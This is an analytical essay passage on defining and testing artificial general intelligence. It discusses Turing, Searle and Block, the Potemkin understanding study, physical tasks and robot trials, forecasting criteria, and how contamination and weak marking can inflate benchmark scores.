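Mazeika and colleagues explain why the difference would eventually matter. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the new jobs they retrained for. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI system able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" could probably learn new jobs as they arose. The condition matters because a developer might instead train a system separately for each kind of work on the list.

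A stricter version of the employment test could check for this. Examiners would give one system a job that didn't exist when its developers built it, along with the training a new employee would get. This is similar to what Nilsson wanted from his teachable machines, and it would bring the economic definition much closer to Chollet's. Someone who only wants to predict unemployment doesn't need the stricter test, since a thousand narrow programs could put just as many people out of work.

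## Does correct behaviour show understanding?

All four definitions rely on tests of what a system does, such as solving puzzles or drafting contracts. If a system that understood nothing could pass these tests, passing would not prove understanding. This hardly matters under the economic definition, because a client can use a good floor plan whether or not the system that drew it understands architecture. It matters a great deal under the most demanding definition, which treats understanding as the reason to expect success on untested tasks.

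### Turing's argument from fairness

The mathematician Alan Turing thought that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, the man pretends to be the woman, and an interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. His case for judging machines this way comes to roughly this:

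1. We can't observe other people's thoughts, so we credit them with thinking because of what they say and do.
2. It would be unfair to hold machines to a different standard.
3. So if a machine holds up under free questioning as well as a person does, we should credit it with thinking too.

Turing defended the first step against the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine thinks until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person.

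He also pointed out that examiners already use a version of the game, the oral exam, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the writer answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the last answer, so a student relying on prepared answers would soon run out of them.

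A casual chat is a much weaker test. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at least a 30% chance of mistaking the machine for the human after five minutes. In a March 2025 study, according to Johnson, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But people are easy to fool. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and using them in questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

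The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the second step in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know to find the best explanation of that behaviour. With an unaided person, we know that a human brain produced the answers. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit. A glance is enough in a grocer's shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitations.

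This seems right, and it explains why a short exam is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a machine. But it is a reason to test machines harder, not to ignore their behaviour, because harder tests can reveal whether a machine only appears to understand.

### Searle's room

In Searle (1980), in *The Chinese Room*, the philosopher John Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. To the people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle argues:

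1. In following the rules, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought and are useful for studying it.

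The systems reply is probably the best answer. On this view, the second premise is true but irrelevant, because Searle is doing the job of a processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself. If anything in the room understands, it is the whole system of rules, records and worker. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

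If we asked the man in Searle's Chinese room about the conversation he had just had in Chinese, he could explain it in Chinese, correct a misunderstanding and perhaps joke about it, but in English he would have no idea what it was about. It isn't obvious that we should believe only his English answer. Searle's intuition that the man doesn't understand Chinese may be right, but it comes from imagining him with a few rule books, and the rules needed to discuss any subject in Chinese would be unlike anything we can easily picture.

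Searle lets the room answer everything correctly, which matters for the definition of AGI because his argument then predicts no failure on any test, so no test could count for or against it. Evidence from inside a computer wouldn't help either. If researchers found a detailed model of a bicycle pump there, Searle could say it was just more symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he was attacking the whole idea that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on what fills them.

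Someone who agrees with Searle can therefore still accept that a system is an AGI, if "AGI" refers to a range of abilities. His view would conflict only with a definition that requires understanding as something beyond those abilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply such a definition.

### Block's look-up machine

Block targets a more specific weakness. He imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's replies all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

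1. This machine can respond sensibly to anything that someone types within the hour.
2. It has no intelligence, because the programmers thought of every reply.
3. So the ability to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies matters too.

Block thinks that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Nearly everyone agrees, but McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that programmers needn't have thought of the replies. If scientists build a working computer model of a mind, another program could convert it automatically into a table. The table would be a faster version of the original, and it would be odd to credit the original with thoughts but deny them to the table without further argument. This weakens the second premise, though it gives no reason to credit a table that people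 wrote by hand with thoughts.

The machine would also be too large to build. Block considers an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because one imaginable exception is enough to refute the claim that being intelligent just means being able to converse sensibly.

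He is right about that, but an examiner needs only evidence about a real machine, not a definition of intelligence that holds in every imaginable world. Good evidence is a result that would be very hard to get without intelligence. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) tries to reconcile the usual philosophical view, that passing the Turing test can't be sufficient for intelligence, with the strong intuition that a machine that passed would deserve to be called intelligent. Treating a pass as evidence instead of logical proof largely reconciles the two.

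A table that could actually exist, stored in a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes), would hold about 10¹³ replies of 100 bytes each. On Block's figures, that is enough to answer one in a hundred of the possible opening sentences, with no storage left for the rest of the conversation. The table might fool an examiner who asked only popular questions, but one who chose questions unpredictably would expose it almost at once.

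McDermott adds that the trick needs a time limit fixed in advance and judges who can't compare notes. If the examiner continues after the hour is up, the machine runs out of replies. Block answers that people can't continue for ever either, since nobody would survive a 500-year test. He concedes that people probably have an unlimited capacity for conversation if we ignore boredom, finite memory and death, but objects that this describes their mental mechanisms, which a strict behaviourist can't mention. His objection is fair against strict behaviourists, but examiners don't have to be behaviourists. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) goes further and argues that the machine's use of language counts against it, rather than its inner workings.

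Block's machine succeeds because its builders knew the limits of the test and could prepare for everything within them. His argument is a good reason to distrust a fixed, finite test, especially a public one, but a much weaker reason to distrust behaviour in general.

Something similar has happened with real models, on a small scale. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes how Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on most multiplication problems of up to four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on problems it had seen but did poorly on others. Covering every product of two five-digit numbers would have taken about 8.1 billion examples and cost more than $12 million. A child who understands long multiplication can multiply longer numbers without new examples. These early models were far weaker than the systems that have since proved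 famous theorems, but Dziri's team could detect the memorising from behaviour alone, by changing the problems and checking the intermediate steps.

### Defining a concept and using it

We trust exams for people, even though those are finite too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the correct pattern is 5-7-5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

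They call any rule *f* for sorting examples into valid and invalid ones an *interpretation*, and the correct rule *f\**. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S for which, among the interpretations that people actually hold:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, any person who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. Suppose people hold only three views of what makes a poem a haiku: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is correct; three lines of 5, 8 and 5; or any three short lines. "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" would be a keystone question, because people with either mistaken view would answer yes. But a machine might use a rule that no person would, such as "5-7-5, unless the poem is about frogs". It would answer the keystone question correctly but misclassify haiku about frogs. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin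 understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

To look for it, they chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a definition as the keystone and asked seven models to define each concept. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had to do three things:

- *Classification:* say whether an example is a genuine instance of the concept.
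- *Generation:* produce an instance that meets certain constraints.
- *Editing:* change or complete an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

GPT-4o, for instance, gave a clear explanation of an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. The failure rates were high throughout:

| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, actual errors | Generation | Editing |
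|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 49% | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | about 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54% | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 57% | about 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66% | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 55% | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

There are two columns for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled those error rates. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will be wrong half the time, so after doubling, 100% means no better than guessing. Critics have objected that this inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. They have a point, since 55% looks like failure on most questions, when the models got nearly three-quarters of them right. The generation and editing rates were not doubled, so they don't need to be halved. For example,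 Claude 3.5 wrote one example for each of the 12 literary techniques and failed on five, which is 42%.

The study's main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to a comparison group of people. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. This is convincing for the rhymes but less so for game theory, where the models failed on an average of 71% of the generation tasks, compared with 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. One game theory task was to invent a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Many economics students could define the term and still make a mistake in the table.

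The models had the opposite trouble with psychological biases, which were their best subject for generation and their worst for classification. The classification task was to spot biases in Reddit posts. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist would have been marked wrong.

A definition is also a doubtful keystone even for people. Students memorise definitions without understanding them, which is why Turing's examiner keeps asking questions. Mancoridis and colleagues partly deal with this by adding correct classifications to the keystone, and report that this only modestly improved performance on ten further questions. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since someone who gets each one right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of doing so.

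Their second procedure needs no human markers. It starts with an exam question that a model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions and answers them, then grades its own answers in a separate conversation. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that, in case it approves of everything. If the model rejects an answer that it gave as correct, either the answer or the grade was wrong. Wrong answers that the model fails to notice don't count, which is why Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a *lower bound*.

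The published rate is 62% overall, ranging from 36% for Claude 3.5 to 86% for Gemini 2.0. These figures are doubled too, so the models' grades differed from what was expected about 31% of the time. Only the undoubled figure could be a lower bound on how often something went wrong, and the problem may not have been a misunderstanding of the concept. A model might fail to include an error when asked to, or reject a correct answer because of a clumsy step in the reasoning.

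In a related check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then classify what they had produced. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the self-grading procedure, at 33% against 23%. This suggests that the two procedures may not measure the same incoherence.

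All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The more lasting result is that a correct definition was weak evidence that a model could use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues learned this by observing what the models did with the concept. Their study supports testing for several signs of understanding, as Bieger and Thórisson recommend, and gives no reason to doubt that behaviour can reveal a lack of understanding.

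### Looking inside

If understanding is an accurate model of something, as Bieger and Thórisson hold, we could also look for that model directly. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents how a bicycle pump works or has only learned what people tend to write about pumps. They could record its internal activity as it reads about tyres at various pressures, then train a simple program, called a *probe*, to predict the pressure from that activity. If the probe succeeds with new descriptions, the activity contains information about the pressure.

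The model might not use it, though, so the researchers would also have to intervene, for example by altering the activity to correspond to a higher pressure and checking how the answers change. At a higher pressure, the piston has to travel further before any air enters the tyre, and each stroke takes more effort. If both answers change in the right direction, the model probably has a connected representation of the pump, which Block's machine would lack.

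Even a clear result would cover only one subject. A model could represent pumps well but rely on shortcuts for brakes, or use its representation of pumps in some conversations but not in others. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent pressure in a form that the probe couldn't read. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), say that symbolic representations emerge naturally as neural networks learn. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell us which representations a given model has. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who also thinks that AGI has arrived, told Johnson that we still lack a detailed account of how these models' abilities emerged.

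### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think good tests make inspection unnecessary. They distinguish two kinds of criticism of language models. An *empirical* critic predicts that a system built the way language models are will fail, and is proved wrong if the system passes a well-made test. A *prescriptive* critic says the system must also be built in a certain way to count. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, we should improve the test.

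Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that models had already passed because they were general. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers planned for, but the language models of 2023 could attempt almost anything that someone could describe. For example, a user could tell a model that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, such as "warm" and "cold". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas has since described language as "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to master everything else. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave them able to do mathematics and play chess.

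Marcus (2023) rejected the claim within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. The ENIAC comparison does show that a system can be general and still perform badly. But very low skill in an area is hard to distinguish from not covering that area, so there is a limit to how badly a general system can perform. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, which shows how large the gaps in a 2023 model could be.

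Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger case in Nature in February 2026, with much better models as evidence. Their argument updates Turing's. Individual people have general intelligence, though nobody knows everything or can do every task. We infer this from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside people's heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models, judged the same way, have general intelligence too, and that the evidence for it is stronger than we ask of people.

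Maudlin's reply to Turing applies here too. We accept weak evidence about an individual because we already know a lot about people in general, so asking for more evidence about machines needn't be a bias. Chen and colleagues also give rather little argument for some of their answers to other objections. They reply to the objection that language models lack a model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Ali Hasan points out in the comments on Daily Nous that this assumes Searle is wrong without arguing the point. Bieger and Thórisson also trust prediction on its own less than any other sign of understanding, although predicting the effects of unfamiliar changes is harder than repeating a correlation.

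Critics also disagree about what a severe gap shows. David Duffy, another commenter, compares the models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have serious memory problems, and doesn't think such a deficit means a person lacks general intelligence. His view is reasonable, and it suggests that Chen and colleagues may be right about intelligence in the everyday sense. But an amnesiac can't learn a new job, and several definitions of AGI require that ability. One can accept that a system is intelligent, and even fairly general, and still deny that it has people's range of abilities.

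### Bach's objection

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, denies that today's systems deserve to be called general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole Internet. It would be more compact than we are and have "read far less than us", yet learn and reason much better.

Language models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put the training text of the 2023 models at hundreds of gigabytes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for 20 years, would get through about 5 gigabytes.

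Chen and colleagues answer that slow learning doesn't mean less intelligence. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who reached it in a single year. That is true, but Chollet would point out that it concerns skill at one game, and that if both masters took up Go, we would expect the faster learner to improve more quickly. Whether that makes the faster learner more intelligent depends on which definition of intelligence one has already accepted.

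Bach's point is more persuasive as a claim about evidence than as a condition for AGI. If a system has read nearly everything, it is hard to find a question it hasn't met in some form, so it is hard to tell whether it worked out the answer. A system that did equally well after reading only a few hundred books must have inferred much more for itself. But as a condition, his standard is too strict. No person has read far less than people do or reasons much better than people can, so everyone would fail it.

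### Evidence that could separate the sides

Followers of Searle expect the same test results as everyone else, so no experiment will settle that dispute. The others are more tractable.

Researchers could repeat the Potemkin study with current models and with people who have defined each concept correctly, and publish the undoubled error rates for both. If people fail about as often and in similar ways, the models' failures were not a kind of misunderstanding unique to models. If people rarely fail, or fail only in a few predictable ways, and the models' mistakes follow no human pattern, then Mancoridis and colleagues were right that exams designed for people are not valid tests of machines.

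Changing familiar rules would also help test understanding. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 + 2 makes a full nine to carry, and so does 2 + 6 plus the one carried. Ananya reports that GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums but far worse than in ordinary arithmetic. If a newer model did equally well in both, that would be some evidence that it had learned the method rather than just memorised common sums, provided that its developer hadn't trained it on base nine.

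A more expensive experiment would test Bach's objection directly. A developer could train a model on text that leaves out a whole subject, such as organic chemistry, then give it the textbook and exercises that a student gets, and finally set it an exam of new problems. If the model did about as well as the student, it would be hard to argue that such systems succeed only by reading everything. If it needed a thousand textbooks, Bach would have good evidence that it learns less efficiently than people, even if it eventually passed the same exam. The comparison would still favour the model somewhat, because it would have read far more than the student about everything else, including physics. For the largest models, only the developers could run this experiment, because they choose the training data.

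## Do physical tasks belong in the definition?

A system that could answer any question about bicycle pumps might still be unable to inflate a tyre. That would disqualify it as an AGI only if the definition includes physical tasks, and many recent definitions don't.

### How physical tasks dropped out

Earlier descriptions of AGI usually included physical tasks. Gubrud's list of jobs included flying an aeroplane, and Minsky described a machine that could grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, people began to use "AGI" for mastery of cognitive tasks, and later for whatever a person can do at a computer with an Internet connection. Google DeepMind made the restriction explicit in its 2023 levels of AGI, which rate systems on "nonphysical tasks".

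This struggle is an example of Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988: what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and the reverse. A common explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and grasping but very little time for algebra, so we don't notice how hard grasping is. The paradox still held to some extent in 2026, when AI systems were proving famous theorems but DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

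Some kinds of movement are much easier for robots than others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI when it started, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He called leaving out physical tasks "a pretty major concession". He guessed that only 10–20% of the economy is pure knowledge work that someone could do from home. A system that could do only that work would still be doing work worth a few trillion dollars a year in the United States alone.

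According to CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, Patel's "ultimate" definition covers about 98% of jobs, but for near-term debates Patel prefers to define AGI as automating 95% of white-collar work, because robotics is advancing more slowly. That is a sensible reason for a forecaster to narrow the question, but it doesn't show that physical skill is irrelevant to general intelligence.

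### Minds and actuators

*A Definition of AGI* argues that a test of intelligence should measure the mind and not the quality of its actuators or sensors. Cases of severe motor disability seem to support this. Stephen Hawking spent his last decades almost completely paralysed, and nobody thought that he had lost his general intelligence. If a person can be generally intelligent without being able to make coffee, it seems arbitrary to require a machine to make it.

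Hawking's case shows that general intelligence doesn't require a working body. It shows less about whether it requires the ability to control one, because his disease attacked the nerve cells that drive the muscles. By contrast, if a language model connected to a good robot arm can't pick up a cup, the arm isn't the cause of the failure.

Other people have had poor control of their movements since birth because of damage to the brain itself, and many of them are highly intelligent. So motor control isn't necessary for human intelligence either. The same reasoning applies to sight and hearing, since blind and deaf people have general intelligence. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points each to visual and auditory processing, and even include a test of how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer.

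A definition of AGI that includes sight, hearing and keeping a beat but excludes handling objects is inconsistent. If "AGI" means only the abilities that every intelligent person must have, then sight and hearing should be excluded too. If it means the abilities that people typically have, then handling objects belongs on the list at least as much as keeping a beat.

Testers can separate the AI's ability from the robot's physical limits by having a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person manages to make coffee and the AI system doesn't, the hardware was good enough. If neither manages it, we learn little about the AI from its failure.

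### What physical tasks add

The simplest argument for including physical tasks is that they make up so much of what people do. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, note that billions of people do physical work. Much of that work also requires thought. A plumber looking for a leak, for example, has to form a theory about hidden pipes and then test it with a wrench.

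Physical work also determines whether AI systems could manage without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Collier interviewed Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with the factories, mines and robots to keep running without any mental or physical help from people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. A system that could do only desk work would still need people to run the power stations, so anyone who cares about AGI for Gubrud's reasons has to include physical work in the definition.

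A third argument for including physical tasks is that they give better evidence of understanding. A badly fixed shelf falls down, while errors in a persuasive report can go unnoticed for years. Physical settings also provide new test items without anyone having to write them, because no two kitchens are quite alike and nobody can publish the answers in advance.

I would not put too much weight on this, because it is a difference of degree.

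Proof checkers and software tests also reject errors, however well the answer is written, and physical errors can take time to appear. A badly fitted brake cable may hold for a month before it slips. Videos of robots raise another problem, because viewers can see that a towel was folded but can't tell whether a person was controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers in October and found that five didn't state whether the robot was acting on its own.

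### A pot of coffee and a model Ferrari

The best-known physical test is the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It must find the kitchen, work out which appliance makes coffee, look for the filters, and cope if there aren't any.

The coffee test has no agreed number of homes, time limit or rule about human help. Ten successes in ten randomly chosen homes would be impressive, but a robot that succeeds only 75% of the time would achieve that in about one in eighteen such trials. A developer could also train a robot to make coffee in thousands of kitchens, and it might still be unable to make tea. The test is a good measure of how well a robot copes with unfamiliar places, but it would be a better test of generality if the examiner chose the chore on the day.

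A forecasting site combines a physical task with several others. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* asks when a single system will meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it.
- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that people can read.
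- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the wording from March 2026. That wording is slightly easier to satisfy than the earlier version in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which also required at least 75% in every exam subject.

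The question was still open in November 2026, when about 1,900 forecasters had a combined estimate of 15 April 2030, compared with September 2032 in March. In a Metaculus snapshot taken between March and November, the estimates were November 2030 for "general" AI and September 2027 for "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics. The model car requirement presumably explains part of that gap, though the other conditions differ too.

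The car condition resolves the objection about actuators because developers may equip the system with any suitable hardware. Manifold's version also requires the system to be "unified", so that it could, for example, report its progress and identify objects during the assembly. This stops a developer from attaching a car-building robot to a chatbot and calling the pair one system. The standard of proof is much weaker. A single demonstration is enough, and under Manifold's version so is a "confident credible statement" from the developers, even if nobody else has seen the assembled car.

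Assembly is hard because errors accumulate. If the model car took 200 steps to build and a robot got each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it would finish about 13% of its cars. The closest example Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 was a robot at Berkeley that positioned the planks of a simple shelf while a person drove all the screws.

### What robots could do by late 2026

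Robots are most reliable where people have arranged the surroundings or simplified the task. The first two rows and the last come from Rivière and Denain, and the other two come from tests that robot companies ran in the autumn.

| Task | Setting | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving varied goods | Warehouses | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists | People deal with the rare items a robot can't handle |
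| Folding towels (Dyna) | Ten commercial clients, three months | Over 200,000 towels, 99% of acceptable quality | None in a separate 24-hour run with napkins |
| Folding clothes (Sunday's Memo) | 20 new homes | 1,860 items in 121 sessions | Remote control for 0.2% of the time |
| Tidying, bed-making and folding towels (Figure) | 30 new homes | 56% of 420 trials | Any safety intervention counted as failure |
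| Assembling furniture | Laboratory | Fragments of the task | A person did the screwing |

Figure's test is the most informative of these because its rules were strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, with no partial credit. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that the robot succeeded in 237 trials. Figure had trained the robot on the three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. The 56% therefore measures how well the robot does familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model really generalises.

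Figure also tested a version without pretraining on its large collection of human behaviour. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that this version succeeded 9% of the time. Both versions used the same hardware and the same training data for the chores, so better pretraining alone cut the failure rate from 91% to 44%. At least half of the weaker version's failures were therefore failures of the mind, in the terms Hendrycks and colleagues use, and it would be a mistake to define AGI in a way that blames them on poor actuators.

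Memo's result measures something different from Figure's, though it looks better. 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time and that the average intervention lasted under three minutes. If each session took an hour, people were in control for about 15 minutes, which means at least five interventions. The 99.8% doesn't measure how well Memo folded the clothes. One commenter asked whether Memo could only fold or could also iron, make beds and put the clothes away.

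In February, Rivière and Denain called the transfer of skills to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and found no robot that had learned new recipes from a few demonstrations. They rated laundry as proven only in the laboratory for most household purposes. Memo has since folded laundry in 20 homes, so some of their other ratings may be out of date too. But the autumn tests showed robots doing known chores in new places, which takes much less generality than learning a new chore as a person would.

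### Driving

Driving provides an example of stronger evidence of a physical ability. AGI Society includes Waymo's comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with human benchmarks among the established tests outside text. They compare crashes of a given severity per mile driven between the driverless cars and human drivers in similar conditions.

The distance matters because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before we could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. By the same reasoning, 300 flawless trials of a household robot would show only that it fails less than 1% of the time, which is little reassurance if a failure would start a fire.

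Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, and they depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and on allowing for minor crashes that people never report. Driverless taxis also work within limited areas, sometimes with people monitoring them. Still, millions of miles on public roads are far better evidence than a video of one good journey. But they are evidence only about driving, and even a car that drives more safely than any person can't do other physical tasks, such as carrying a suitcase upstairs.

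### How much each definition would change

The definition based on checked action already includes physical tasks. Removing them would change it a great deal, because a system that could explain a pump but not use one might then qualify as artificial general intelligence.

If the definition included physical tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to add motor skills and touch, which the psychological theory behind their list already includes. If each were worth ten points and GPT-5 scored zero on both, its 57 points would be out of 120, or about 48%. The larger effect would be that no system could get full marks without a body to control. Burnell and colleagues would have less to change, since one of their ten faculties already covers producing actions.

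Chollet's formula could stay as it is, because it applies to folding shirts as well as solving puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's phrase "any skill a human can" acquire already seems to cover riding a bicycle. The foundation's tests would need much more work, because practice with real objects is slow and expensive, and testers can't reset a kitchen as exactly as a computer game.

OpenAI's Charter never excluded physical work, so the wording of the economic definition wouldn't change either, but the way people usually apply it would change more than for any of the other definitions. If Karpathy's guess is right, a system that did all pure knowledge work would do at most a fifth of the economy's work. Doing the paperwork of nurses and builders as well would raise that share somewhat, but it would have to more than double to count as "most".

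## What makes a demonstration trustworthy

A video of a robot assembling a model Ferrari shows only that it can do so at least once with those parts. To support a claim of general ability, the system must have worked out how to do the task rather than remembered a solution, and the task must require the claimed ability. We also need to know how many attempts failed, how well people do under the same conditions, and whether the trials cover the range of tasks in the claim.

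### How a good score can mislead

*Contamination* raises a system's score because the system remembers some of the answers from its training data. Suppose a system can solve half of an exam by itself, but 40% of the questions were in its training data along with their answers. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 70%. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of such a score comes from memory. Erik Arakelyan, a language researcher, told Ananya that nobody can prove or disprove contamination unless the company releases its training data.

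A system can also look up the answers. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the mathematician who maintains the list of problems objected that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the existing literature, and OpenAI deleted the post. Finding those solutions may still have been useful.

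The usual way to prevent a model from training on test questions is to keep them private. This works only if the developer can't collect the questions while its model answers them, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* requires providers to retain no data from its private tasks. Nobody can keep open problems private, so someone who knows the field has to search the literature for existing solutions.

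A test has weak *construct validity* if a system can do well on it without the ability the test is named after. One old test of common sense describes a tree crashing through a roof and asks what now needs repairing. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can pick the roof without understanding the scene. Ananya reports that when Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned such sentences into nonsense, a language model still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

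Marking can cause the same problem. In SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, a system has to fix a fault in a real software project and gets credit if the project's automatic tests then pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the passing fixes because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a system that scored 80% would have produced usable fixes for about 40% of the tasks. Maintainers reject people's code too, so the fair comparison is with human fixes that pass the same tests. Test designers could ask maintainers to judge a random sample of both kinds of fix and publish the results next to the automatic score.

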